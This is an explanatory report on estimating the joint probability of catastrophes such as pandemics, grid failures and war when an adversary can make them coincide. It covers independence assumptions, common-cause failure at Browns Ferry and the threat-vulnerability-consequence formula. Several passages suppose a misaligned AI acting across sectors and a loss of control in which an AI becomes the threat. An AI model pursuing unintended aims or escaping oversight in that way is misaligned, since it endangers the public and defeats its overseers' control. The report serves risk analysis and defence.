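# Estimating catastrophic risk when an adversary can make disasters happen together

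## What independence means and why risk estimates assume it

Catastrophic risk assessment is the practice of estimating how likely very large disasters are and how much harm they would do. Assessors usually study disasters such as pandemics, long failures of the electricity grid and wars, and mostly take them one at a time. Some decisions also depend on how likely several disasters are to happen together, which is harder to estimate. The common shortcut is to multiply the separate probabilities, which works only if the disasters are independent of one another. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when an adversary (an agent, human or AI, that chooses its actions to cause harm or to gain from it, and adapts to defences) may be able to cause several disasters or choose when they happen.

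### From one probability to several

The marginal probability of an event is its probability taken by itself, whatever happens with the others. The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen in the same period. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B once one knows that A has happened. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, their notes for an MIT course, define it as a ratio: of all the cases in which A happens, the share in which B happens too. Rearranging the ratio gives the multiplication rule:

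P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

This rule holds for any two events. Orloff and Bloom illustrate it with two cards drawn from a deck. The chance that the first card is a spade is 1/4. The chance that the second is a spade, if nobody has looked at the first, is also 1/4. But if the first card is a spade, only 12 of the remaining 51 cards are spades, so the chance of two spades is 1/4 × 12/51, or about 5.9%. Multiplying the marginals, 1/4 × 1/4, would give 6.25%, which is slightly too high even though both marginals are exactly right.

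Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The probability that both happen equals P(A) × P(B) only when they are independent. Two tosses of a coin are normally independent, but Orloff and Bloom point out that even this needs checking, since a coin that landed in honey on the first toss may behave differently on the second.

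Independence is a very specific assumption about how events are related, so it isn't a neutral default when one knows nothing about their relationship. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a square of area 1 containing two shapes, whose areas of 0.29 and 0.22 represent the probabilities of two events. The area where the shapes overlap is the joint probability. It can be anything from zero to 0.22, depending on where the shapes are placed, but independence requires it to be exactly 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.0638.

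With three events the rule gains a term:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of three or more events can give the wrong probability that all of them happen, even if every pair is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the events "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two match" each have probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. But all three happen whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, while multiplying their probabilities gives 1/8.

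Now take a severe pandemic, a long national grid failure and a major war, and give each a marginal probability of 1% a year, counting every way it could come about, deliberate ones included. The figures are illustrative and make the arithmetic easy, but for the pandemic at least 1% is not absurd. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic is 5–25% over five years. That comes to between 1% and 6% a year, if every year carries the same chance and the years are independent of one another. (So even a change of units can bring in an independence assumption.)

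Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million a year. Getting that number from the full rule requires assuming that a country in a severe pandemic is exactly as likely to lose its grid as in any other year, and that a country with both a pandemic and a blackout is exactly as likely as usual to be in a major war. Both assumptions may be close to true, but they are claims about epidemics, power engineering and international politics, and they need evidence.

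Assuming independence without evidence can distort a probability estimate, as happened in the British murder trial of Sally Clark, who was accused of killing her two infants. An expert witness took a published estimate of the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green called the calculation invalid. Squaring requires the two deaths to be independent, but nobody had offered evidence that they were, and unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. He added that the error was probably very large and almost certainly ran against the defendant, because it made two natural deaths look far rarer than they are.

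Wrongly assuming independence can distort the chance that all three disasters happen far more than the chance that at least one does. In the running example, independence puts the chance of at least one disaster at 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97% a year. If the three disasters always came in the same years, it would be 1%. The assumption therefore overstates this risk by at most a factor of about three, which errs on the side of caution. For the chance of all three, the error can be much larger, and it understates the risk. The National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998), an appendix to a report on aircraft safety, gives the general pattern that assuming independence understates the chance that several failures all occur and overstates the chance that at least one does. This holds when failures tend to come together and reverses when one makes the other less likely.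 The rest of this report is mainly about the chance that all the disasters happen.

### Why the product is the default

Risk estimates assume independence largely because of how institutions divide the work. Under the method in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a department or other government body owns each risk in the British national assessment and assesses its likelihood and impact. This is a sensible way to estimate the probability of each risk on its own, because epidemics, transformers and alliance politics mostly have different experts, who work from different records. RAND's 2024 assessment of six global hazards also assesses each hazard separately.

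Nobody is then responsible for assessing the connections between risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that the British assessments before the pandemic "essentially focused on single emergencies". In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the official in charge of the assessments that many risks enable or amplify others and that the method did not capture this well enough. She agreed that it was something to explore, some months before the pandemic began. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and eight "linked scenarios", but the linked scenarios seem to be variants of a single hazard, such as floods from the sea, rivers and surface water, rather than combinations of different hazards.

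Academic researchers also assess hazards in isolation, sometimes even when a single physical event produces several. *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025) gives the example of volcanic assessments that consider ash fall but neglect the mudflows, hot gas currents and toxic gases that can accompany it.

Once separate teams have estimated the probability of each event on its own, multiplying those probabilities is the only way to get a joint estimate without further work. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Combining and Portraying Risks*, guidance from the US agency that runs many of the country's large dams, states that if events are independent, one can estimate the probability of each without considering whether the others have occurred. Without independence, a full description of three events takes seven numbers instead of three, and a full description of six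 takes 63. The 87 standalone British risks form 3,741 pairs alone. The Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that an analysis of how risks connect may be "challenging and resource-intensive", but still wanted the government to do one.

Analysts also often lack data on dependence. Ferson and colleagues write that analysts usually model the marginal distributions first and then the dependence between them, and that the second step gets considerably less attention though it matters perhaps just as much. They add that some analysts recognise its importance but ignore it because they have nothing to build a model on. This is almost unavoidable for catastrophes. If a pandemic, a grid failure and a war each have a 1% chance a year, a century of records will contain about one of each, which is too few to estimate how often they coincide. The National Research Council says that analysts assume independence "routinely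 because it simplifies the analysis", and that the consequences can be severe.

The 2016 US presidential election suggests that careful work on the marginals, the distributions for each event taken alone, does not limit the damage from wrongly assuming independence. In *Independence Assumptions*, notes for a forecasting course, Denain, Steinhardt and Shah build a simple model that pools the polls in each state, gives each state its own random error and simulates all fifty. It puts Hillary Clinton's chance of winning above 99%, and the answer stays above 99% with a distribution that allows larger errors in each state. The model treats the states' errors as independent, so a miss in one state tends to cancel a miss in another. Real polls can miss in the same direction in many states at once, and modelling each state's own error more carefully does not account for this.

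### Three sources of dependence

In a cascade, one disaster causes another. According to the British guide, a national power outage can set off a rapid "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. In the running example, a war could destroy parts of the grid, or a pandemic could keep the people who run it at home. Often people's response to the first disaster causes the second. In the National Research Council's example, one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails and the crew then shut down the other, so the aircraft loses both although only one malfunctioned. Similarly, lockdowns in response to the pandemic accounted for part of a 25% fall in British GDP between February and April 2020.

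Causation runs in one direction here, but the probabilities alone don't show which. If a war raises the probability of a grid failure that year to ten times its marginal value, then learning of a grid failure raises the probability of a war that year by the same factor. This follows from the multiplication rule, which gives the same joint probability starting from either event.

Two disasters can also happen together because they share a cause, even if neither causes the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could lead to civilisational collapse, distinguishes this case from cascades, since shared models or infrastructure can produce simultaneous failures without one triggering another. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several components or systems fail from one shared cause, and they have studied it most closely in nuclear plants. Ferson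 and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a common manufacturer among the usual causes.

*Assessing the Risks of Typhoon-Induced Multi-Hazards in South Korea* (2025) covers storm surge, wind and rain at coastal sites. At Wando, if the three were independent, levels that each occur on average once in ten years would occur together about once in 1,000 years. They actually occur together at least once every 30 years on average, because a single typhoon brings all three. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than thirty.

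A shared cause can raise the joint probability without changing the marginals, which makes it easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that one year in ten is a year of deep economic depression, which diverts money and attention from disease surveillance, grid maintenance and diplomacy. In those years each of the three disasters has a 9.1% chance, and in all other years a 0.1% chance. Averaged over all years, each still has a marginal probability of 1%. Suppose also that the three are independent within any given year. The joint probability is then 0.1 × 0.091³ + 0.9 × 0.001³, or about 75 in a million. Multiplying the three expert teams' estimates gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 75 even though each estimate is correct.

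Something similar happened to mortgage securities in 2008. According to Denain and colleagues, banks pooled risky home loans and sold the safest slices as nearly riskless, assuming that defaults were independent or at least not strongly correlated. A national fall in house prices then caused many borrowers to default at once.

An adversary may attempt a campaign, a coordinated attempt to bring about two or more disasters together. A typhoon also brings surge, wind and rain together, but an adversary can choose the combination deliberately, because the second disaster does more harm when the first has already exhausted the people who would respond. It can wait for a natural disaster and add another, and it can learn from a failed attempt. It also reacts to defences. Protecting one target may well send an attacker to another, whereas a sea wall in one town does not steer the next storm towards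 a town without one. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on what the defender does, and past frequencies are a much poorer guide to it than they are for storms.

An adversary can also lower the joint probability. If a group has the means for only one attack, the probability of two attacks by that group in the same year is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

British practice recognises part of the difference. The Cabinet Office method scores malicious risks by weighing an attacker's intent against its capability and the vulnerability of its targets. It looks two years ahead instead of five because, according to the 2026 guide, malicious threats can change quickly. Likelihoods for malicious and non-malicious risks therefore can't be multiplied together directly, since a joint probability needs a single period. But each score still covers only one scenario.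 If the same hostile state has the intent and capability behind several entries on the register, their likelihoods rise and fall together. The separate scores don't record this, even though the guide warns that states may target power grids, undersea cables, pipelines and transport, and tells organisations to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies happened at once.

Dividing risk estimation among separate teams would work even less well against an AI adversary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once. It also notes that AI cuts across expert communities, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, that think about risk very differently. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could in principle act in several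 of these fields, so a biosecurity team and a grid security team might each be estimating one part of what the same system would do.

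## How one coordinating agent changes the joint probability

A small model shows how much difference an adversary could make. Suppose there are two kinds of year. In an ordinary year the pandemic, the grid failure and the war are independent, and each has probability p. With probability c, though, an adversary attempts a campaign to bring about all three, and in such a year each disaster happens with probability s. Suppose also that within a campaign one success makes the others neither more nor less likely. Averaging over both kinds of year gives:

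joint probability = c × s³ + (1 − c) × p³

The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the depression years, but campaign years are much rarer and much worse.

### A rare campaign and three familiar disasters

This example uses illustrative values of p = 1%, c = 0.1% and s = 50%, so a campaign comes once in a thousand years on average and each part of it has an even chance of success. Each marginal probability is then c × s + (1 − c) × p, or 1.049%, up from 1%. No expert team would notice the change, because the British range for a catastrophic pandemic runs from about 1% to 6% a year. But the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.125 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 1.26 in 10,000. Multiplying the three new marginals gives 1.15 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 109.

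Most of the error comes from the last step of the multiplication rule, which uses the probability of a war given a pandemic and a grid failure. About 5% of the pandemics in this model happen in campaign years, so learning of a pandemic raises the probability of a grid failure that year from 1.05% to 3.3%. If a pandemic and a grid failure both happen in a year, there is a 71% chance that it is a campaign year, and the probability of a war is 36%.

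Looking at the disasters in pairs gives little warning of this. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give a formula for the probability that two yes-or-no risks both happen:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two risks, and independence makes it zero. In the campaign model ρ is about 0.023 for any two of the disasters, which an analyst could easily round to zero. The error also grows quickly as the campaign takes in more disasters:

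| Disasters in the campaign | Probability that all happen | Product of the marginals | Ratio | Campaigns are the main cause once c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350 in a million | 110 in a million | 3.2 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 3 | 126 in a million | 1.15 in a million | 109 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 4 | 62.5 in a million | 0.012 in a million | about 5,200 | 1 in 6 million |

The threshold in the last column is roughly p/s raised to the power of the number of disasters. For three disasters it is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. Anyone who puts the chance of all three at one in a million is therefore claiming, usually without saying so, that c, the annual chance of a campaign, is well below 8 in a million. An analyst might be 99% sure that no capable adversary exists, and think that one that did exist would try about once a century. That still puts c at 1 in 10,000, more than ten times the threshold.

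Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make a more general version of this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). An expert's calculation gives the probability of an outcome assuming the argument behind it is sound. If the chance that the argument is flawed is much larger than the probability it yields, the estimate is suspect. A one-in-a-million estimate that assumes the disasters are independent is therefore suspect unless the chance of a relevant flaw in that assumption is also tiny.

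The result depends on s much more than on c. Halving c halves the campaign term, but halving s divides it by eight. If each part of the campaign had only a 10% chance, the joint probability would be about 2 in a million, roughly twice the product of the marginals. Treating the successes within a campaign as independent may understate the risk. If one plan either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, the joint probability would be about 500 in a million, four times the figure in the table.

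The chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, as it usually does when the joint probability rises. It is 3.05% in the campaign model, compared with 3.11% for three independent disasters with the same marginal probabilities.

Investors have relied on this sort of multiplication. *A Catastrophe Bond Niche* (Woo, 2004) describes a bond that the reinsurer Swiss Re sold to pass on the risk of a sharp rise in deaths. Woo, who worked for the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, thought investors would most likely lose money only if several uncommon disasters struck within three years, such as a pandemic and a mass-casualty attack. Three pandemics a century give a probability of about 9% over three years. Multiplying this by a 1% chance of the attack gives 0.09%, which Woo put at roughly 0.1%. He argued that pairing the disasters made the bond viable, because the low probability of one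 reduces the effect of uncertainty about the other. This works if the disasters are independent. If one adversary could make them coincide, uncertainty about that adversary would carry over almost directly into the joint probability. With the same individual probabilities, the joint probability could be as high as 1% if such attacks happened only in three-year periods with a pandemic.

### How an adversary makes disasters coincide

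An adversary able to cause several disasters can raise their joint probability most simply by timing them to coincide. Three rare disasters seldom happen in the same year by chance, and hardly ever in the same week. Insurance modellers already allow for such coordination on a smaller scale. RMS's *Terrorism Modeling 101* (2014) treats attacks on two or more targets at once as a single event, whose likelihood modellers estimate from terrorist groups' ability to coordinate. Deloughery's *Simultaneous Attacks by Terrorist Organisations* (2013) finds that up to a quarter of the attacks in two major databases may belong to simultaneous campaigns, though nearly all of those attacks were far smaller than the disasters considered here.

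An adversary that can cause only one disaster can still make two more likely to coincide by waiting for another to happen naturally. Suppose it can attack once in the next ten years, and each year has a 1% chance of a natural pandemic. If it picks the year at random, the chance that a pandemic comes in the same year is 1%. If it waits for a pandemic, and attacks in the tenth year if none has come by then, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Waiting makes the coincidence nearly ten times as likely, even though the adversary attacks exactly once in either case.

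Waiting for a natural disaster may also make an attack easier. Berrebi and Ostwald (2011), in *Earthquakes, hurricanes, and terrorism*, reason that recovery work takes resources away from security, and they find more terrorism after deadly natural disasters, mainly in low- and middle-income countries. They also say disasters could reduce terrorism, since a disaster may damage a terrorist group itself, and the group may lose sympathy if it attacks people in distress.

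An adversary can also use a weakness that several systems share. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) notes that a few pieces of software run on most of the internet's end devices, so one newly discovered flaw can expose millions of machines at once. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) gives the example of fifteen weaknesses in one web framework, each with a 2% chance of being exploited. Treating them as independent puts the chance of at least one exploitation at 26%, while treating the framework as a single unit puts it at 2%, about thirteen times lower. If the weaknesses really are exploited either all together or not at all, independence understates the chance that all fifteen are exploited by a far larger factor, putting it at about 3 in 10²⁶ instead of 2%.

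Systems that look separate may share a weakness because the same kind of AI model helped build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that security reviews work because the developer, the reviewer and the tester tend to miss different things. If one model does all three jobs, a flaw it tends to miss can get past every stage. Using different models may help less than one would hope. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs had substantial failures in common.

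A shared weakness also attracts attackers. Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, observes that the most vulnerable of several prize targets may be the most likely to be attacked. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this for a group of AI agents that rely on one shared component. The attacker's gain is proportional to the number of agents, while its cost rises with the square of the attack probability it chooses. The attacker's best choice is then proportional to the number of agents, so doubling that number doubles the probability of an attack that hits them all, until it reaches 1. This is a theorem about a simple model, not a measurement of real attackers, but it shows why c may not stay fixed as more systems depend on the same component.

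Finally, the three disasters draw on the same doctors, engineers, soldiers, money and ministers. An adversary that uses these up with one disaster can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. If the chances of success for the three attempts in a campaign were 50%, 70% and 90%, the joint probability would be about 316 in a million instead of 126. Shortages can also turn a smaller event into a disaster. A blackout that full repair crews would end in two days may last for weeks if half the crews are ill.

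### Why past records don't show the dependence

If campaigns come once in a thousand years on average, a century of records has a 90% chance of containing none. The records would then describe only ordinary years, in which the disasters are independent in this model. A statistician who tested those records for dependence would correctly find none, and a second century without a campaign would strengthen that finding.

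The underlying difficulty is that observing events differs from intervening on them. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes the probability of Y when we see that X has a certain value from the probability of Y when someone sets X to that value, written do(X = x). These probabilities can differ, and we cannot infer from the distribution of the observed data alone how that distribution would change if outside conditions changed. We also need causal assumptions about which relationships would stay the same. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) adds that, in principle, even an arbitrarily small intervention can make the distribution under intervention differ from the observed one by an arbitrarily large amount.

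Suppose the lights in two houses have gone on and off independently for years. The record gives a good estimate of how often both are off by chance, but it can't show what would happen if someone got the keys to both houses, because that person would be a common cause that was absent when the record was made. Pandemics and grid failures could be similar. Past frequencies are good evidence about p and about natural links between the disasters, but they contain almost no information about c or s. Estimating those requires knowledge of who could reach several systems at once and what they would want to do.

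### Expected losses may still add up

Dependence between disasters doesn't change their total expected loss, which is the sum of their separate expected losses, as long as each disaster does the same harm whether or not the others happen. World Finance's *Correlated risks* gives the example of two insurance policies, each with a 10% chance of a $100 loss. The expected total is $20 however the losses are related, but the probability that the insurer pays both rises from 1% if they are independent to 10% if they always happen together.

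An adversary can make the worst outcomes much more likely without changing the average loss. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two risks with fixed marginals, the correlation, the chance that both happen and the variability of the total always rise together. A government could ignore this if it cared only about average losses over many years, but not if it had to survive each year.

Three catastrophes at once would probably do more harm than the same three spread over a century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that interactions can change the losses themselves, so an analyst can't simply reuse expected losses from studies of each disaster in isolation. Suppose each disaster alone costs 100 units, any two together cost 200, and all three together cost 10,000 because nobody is left to organise a recovery. If the disasters are independent but have the same marginal probabilities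 as in the campaign model, the expected loss is about 3.16 units a year. In the campaign model it is 4.37, nearly 40% more, and almost all of the difference comes from the chance of all three happening together, which is about 1 in 8,000.

Whether losses compound is partly an empirical question. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) compares the combined loss from pairs of simultaneous shocks to food production with the sum of the losses from each shock alone. The combined loss can be larger or smaller than the sum, so neither result should be assumed.

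### Adversaries that can attack only once

The model assumes an adversary that attempts every attack at once, but many adversaries can carry out only one, which lowers the joint probability. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), a single attacker sees how well each target is protected and attacks one of them, usually the least protected. The attack probabilities add up to 1, and an attack on one target rules out an attack on the others, an extreme case of negative dependence.

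Some evidence suggests that real attackers switch targets like this. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, hijackings fell after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but the economists Enders and Sandler found that other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, replaced them about one for one. START, a US research consortium on terrorism, reports that in 2003 stronger defences at the US embassy in Turkey led an al-Qaeda cell to attack a British consulate instead. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, caution that such switching is far from inevitable. Research on crime prevention often finds that protecting one place also reduces crime at places the protection wasn't meant to cover. In that case, the risks rise and fall together as defences lapse or improve, which is again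 positive dependence.

The joint probability depends heavily on whether the adversary causes one disaster instead of the others or several together. Suppose the adversary in the model, still active in one year in a thousand, picks one of the three disasters at random and has a 50% chance of causing it, while the other two keep their ordinary 1% chance. The chance of all three is then 1.05 in a million, almost exactly the product of the marginals. An adversary therefore makes that product a poor estimate only if it can cause or time several of the disasters.

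However, coordinated attacks can still account for most of the joint risk even if few adversaries have that ability. If 1 in 100 adversaries could attempt all three attacks and the rest could attack only one target, the annual chance of a full campaign would be 1 in 100,000. The campaign term would be 1.25 in a million, still more than the chance of all three disasters happening by accident. Averaging over many weak adversaries and one strong one is therefore of little use to an analyst, since the strong one supplies most of the joint risk.

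A success may also alert defenders elsewhere. In his paper on terrorism risk, Woo argues that security tightens after a spectacular attack, so follow-up attacks tend to fail and a patient group will wait until vigilance fades. He models security as either relaxed or strict, and in the simplest version attacks succeed only when it is relaxed. If attackers take two years on average to succeed once security is relaxed, and strict security lasts four years, successes come every six years on average instead of every two.

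Alerting can reduce the joint probability within a campaign too. If the chances of success fell from 50% for the first disaster to 25% for the second and 10% for the third, the probability of all three would be about 13.5 in a million. That is about a tenth of the original figure but still more than ten times the product of the marginals. For alerting to work, defenders must have time to react, hear from defenders in other fields and know what to look for. An adversary that expects defenders to be alerted has a reason to strike everywhere at once. In Woo's model, a spectacular attack may consist of strikes at several places, so alerting makes a second campaign less likely but does little about the strikes within the first.

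### When multiplying is good enough

Multiplying the marginals reasonably estimates the chance that all the disasters happen if no cascade or natural common cause links them and no adversary can cause or time more than one. If such an adversary might exist, the product is still adequate when c is well below the threshold, which is about (p/s)³ for three disasters. An analyst can show that c is well below it with evidence that campaigns are very unlikely or that s is small, for example because the systems have separate controls and staff. Evidence about s matters more because the threshold depends on the cube of s.

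Multiplying the individual probabilities also works for common events. If each of three hazards had a 20% chance in an ordinary year, the same campaign would raise the chance of all three only from 0.80% to 0.81%, because they would coincide by chance far more often than through a campaign. For rarer disasters, multiplying is accurate only if campaigns are extremely rare. If each disaster had a 0.1% chance in an ordinary year, one campaign in 125 million years, with a 50% chance of causing each disaster, would contribute as much to the joint probability as chance does.

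## Finding hidden independence assumptions in an existing estimate

An estimate can depend on independence without the word appearing anywhere in it. Often the only trace is a multiplication sign, or a spreadsheet cell that multiplies two others. Someone checking another person's number should therefore start with the arithmetic and leave the quality of the separate inputs for later:

1. Write out the calculation and mark every place where it multiplies probabilities, or averages of any kind.
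2. At each mark, check whether the second number is a conditional probability or only a marginal one. If it is marginal, the calculation assumes independence.
3. List what could link the two: one event causing the other, a shared cause, or an adversary able to reach both.
4. Replace the second number with the highest value those links make plausible, and recalculate. Setting it to 1 gives a ceiling. If the decision would be the same even then, the assumption does no harm.

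### Where the multiplication happens

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of smaller failures. An AND-gate marks a failure that happens only if every failure below it happens. The simplest calculation multiplies the probabilities of those lower failures, which assumes they are independent. Suppose a waterworks loses pressure only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. Multiplying gives a 1 in a million chance of losing pressure. An auditor would look for anything that both pumps rely on, such as a power supply, a control program or a maintenance crew. Sometimes the tree already contains the shared item, but under a different name in each branch, so the calculation treats its failure as two independent events.

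Estimates of deliberate attacks often multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the product is 1 in 100,000. But an adversary that has completed the first two steps probably has the money, skill and patience that the other three require. If its chance at each of those is 50%, the probability of the whole attack is 1 in 800, which is 125 times higher. The correction can also lower the estimate, if the early steps alert the defenders. Long chains deserve particular suspicion because each extra step lowers the product, so the estimate can be too low even when every figure looks cautious.

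Even if a risk register with one row per hazard contains no multiplication, readers assume independence when they multiply the likelihoods of two rows to estimate the chance that both hazards happen. One way to check this assumption is to add a column for each thing that could affect several hazards, such as a hostile state, a software supplier or a fuel shortage, and mark the rows it could affect. If a column has marks in two rows, readers should not multiply their likelihoods without further evidence.

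An independence assumption is harder to spot when an estimate multiplies averages, because each average may be accurate. An average over all days, sites or adversaries doesn't show whether the bad values of one factor coincide with the bad values of another. The best-known formula in security risk analysis has this weakness.

### Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, calls multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence "a widely used approach". RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) gives each term a measurable meaning. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Vulnerability is the probability that damage occurs, given such an attack, and consequence is the size and type of the damage if the attack succeeds. With these definitions,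 the formula uses the multiplication rule for probabilities, then multiplies the result by the loss, which correctly gives the expected loss per year.

The words "given such an attack" are easy to overlook. Suppose a site's defence is down on one day in ten, an attack always succeeds on those days and always fails on the others, and an attacker strikes on one day in ten. A security team reports a vulnerability of 10%, an intelligence team reports a threat of 10% a day, and multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of a successful attack on any given day. But if the attacker can see when the defence is down and strikes only then, every attack succeeds, and the true chance is 10%. Both teams' figures are correct, but the formula requires the vulnerability on days when an attack happens, which is 100%.

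In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a correction, the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V

Here the covariance is 0.09, nine times the product that the analyst reported. Including consequence makes the error larger. If the hospital also has no spare beds on the bad day, so that a successful attack would cause 1,000 units of harm instead of the usual 100, the average consequence is 190. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of 1.9 units a day, but the true figure is 100.

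This kind of error can reverse the ranking of targets, because it can affect some more than others. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula for making no adjustment for correlations among its components. For example, a second site might have its defence down on three days in ten and be attacked on one day in five, by attackers who can't tell when the defence is down. The formula gives 1% for the site above and 6% for the second, so a government relying on it would spend its money on the second. The true figures are 10% and 6%, so the first site is at greater risk.

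Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula don't simply add up across targets, that the scores don't show how best to divide a budget, and that the inputs are subjective and ambiguous. He argued that analysts should model how intelligent opponents pursue their goals instead of assigning probabilities to their actions directly.

Two years later, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached a similar verdict on the department's methods. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down risk, but concluded that their product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the three are usually not independent and because they feed back on one another. Correct conditional probabilities would account for the dependence but not the feedback. If the defender in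 the example halves the downtime to one day in twenty, the attacker might strike half as often, find another way in or move to another site, and the product doesn't show which.

Feedback can arise without an adversary. In its table for flood risk, the Council notes that better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a flood does get through. Even so, it judged the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which use the same product, to be near the state of the art. Unlike an attack, high water is no more likely to come when a levee is under repair.

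In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists applied the formula to AI in a report that gives each of the three factors a chapter and sorts policy proposals by which factor they would reduce. The Federation warns that the factors do not always behave like independent variables, since attackers adapt and weaknesses may shift in response to defences. Citing Cox, it therefore describes the formula as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". In one of the report's examples, vaccination against polio reduced the threat as well as people's vulnerability.

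The caveat matters more for AI than for most subjects. The Federation argues that weak oversight of a very capable system could lead to a loss of control, after which the system would itself be a threat, so threat would depend directly on vulnerability. Multiplying separate threat and vulnerability scores for a misaligned AI would treat the two as independent and exclude the scenario that the estimate is supposed to cover.

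### Common-cause failure and the Browns Ferry fire

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, though without an adversary. A reactor has several systems that can cool its fuel, so a large release of radioactivity requires a series of failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed, estimated that a person living near a reactor had a one in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident each year. An estimate that small depends heavily on how analysts treat failures that happen together. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits the study with the first guidance on how to model such failures.

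Seven months before the study's final version appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused such a failure. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle set fire to a temporary seal where cables passed through a wall. The cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The Commission's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) recounts that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, and that only creative action by the operators prevented damage to the reactors. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, explains that the fire damaged the power and control cables of both the safety systems and their backups. An AND-gate with those systems as separate inputs would have multiplied several small probabilities, even though a single fire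 could disable the systems together.

In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to separate the cables of a main safety system from those of its backup, or to insulate them heavily. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98* reports that about two decades later, the Commission's inspectors found that many reactors still didn't comply. An auditor who assumed the safeguards were separate because the rules required it would have been wrong about those plants.

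The simplest way to put common-cause failure into a calculation is the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes it as splitting a component's failure rate in two: a share β comes from common causes, and the remaining 1 − β from the component's own random failures. The model assumes that a common cause, when it occurs, disables every component in the group. If each of two pumps fails with probability q, then to a close approximation:

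P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If β is 10% for the two waterworks pumps, each with q = 1 in 1,000, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pumps are therefore about 100 times as likely to fail together as the fault tree implied, even though nine failures in ten are independent. A third identical pump would lower the independent estimate to one in a billion, but in the beta-factor model the chance that all three fail stays at about 1 in 10,000. An auditor can therefore check how an estimate changes with each added safeguard. If each one cuts the estimate by another factor of 1,000 and it never levels off, the author has probably left out common causes.

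Choosing β is harder than using it. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of estimation methods described the data as extremely sparse and had to test the methods on simulated failures.

### Why a beta factor from accidents doesn't cover attacks

Analysts usually left sabotage out of these calculations. About a decade after the Reactor Safety Study, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of probabilistic risk assessment stated that nobody had estimated the risk of sabotage, mainly because it was hard to quantify how often anyone would attempt it. Plants dealt with the threat separately, through security. In at least one exception, Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues (1986) estimated how often sabotage or tampering would melt a reactor core, in order to rank changes to plant design. Leaving out a term because it is hard to estimate is reasonable if the result is labeled "accidents only", but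 without that label readers will take the missing term to be zero.

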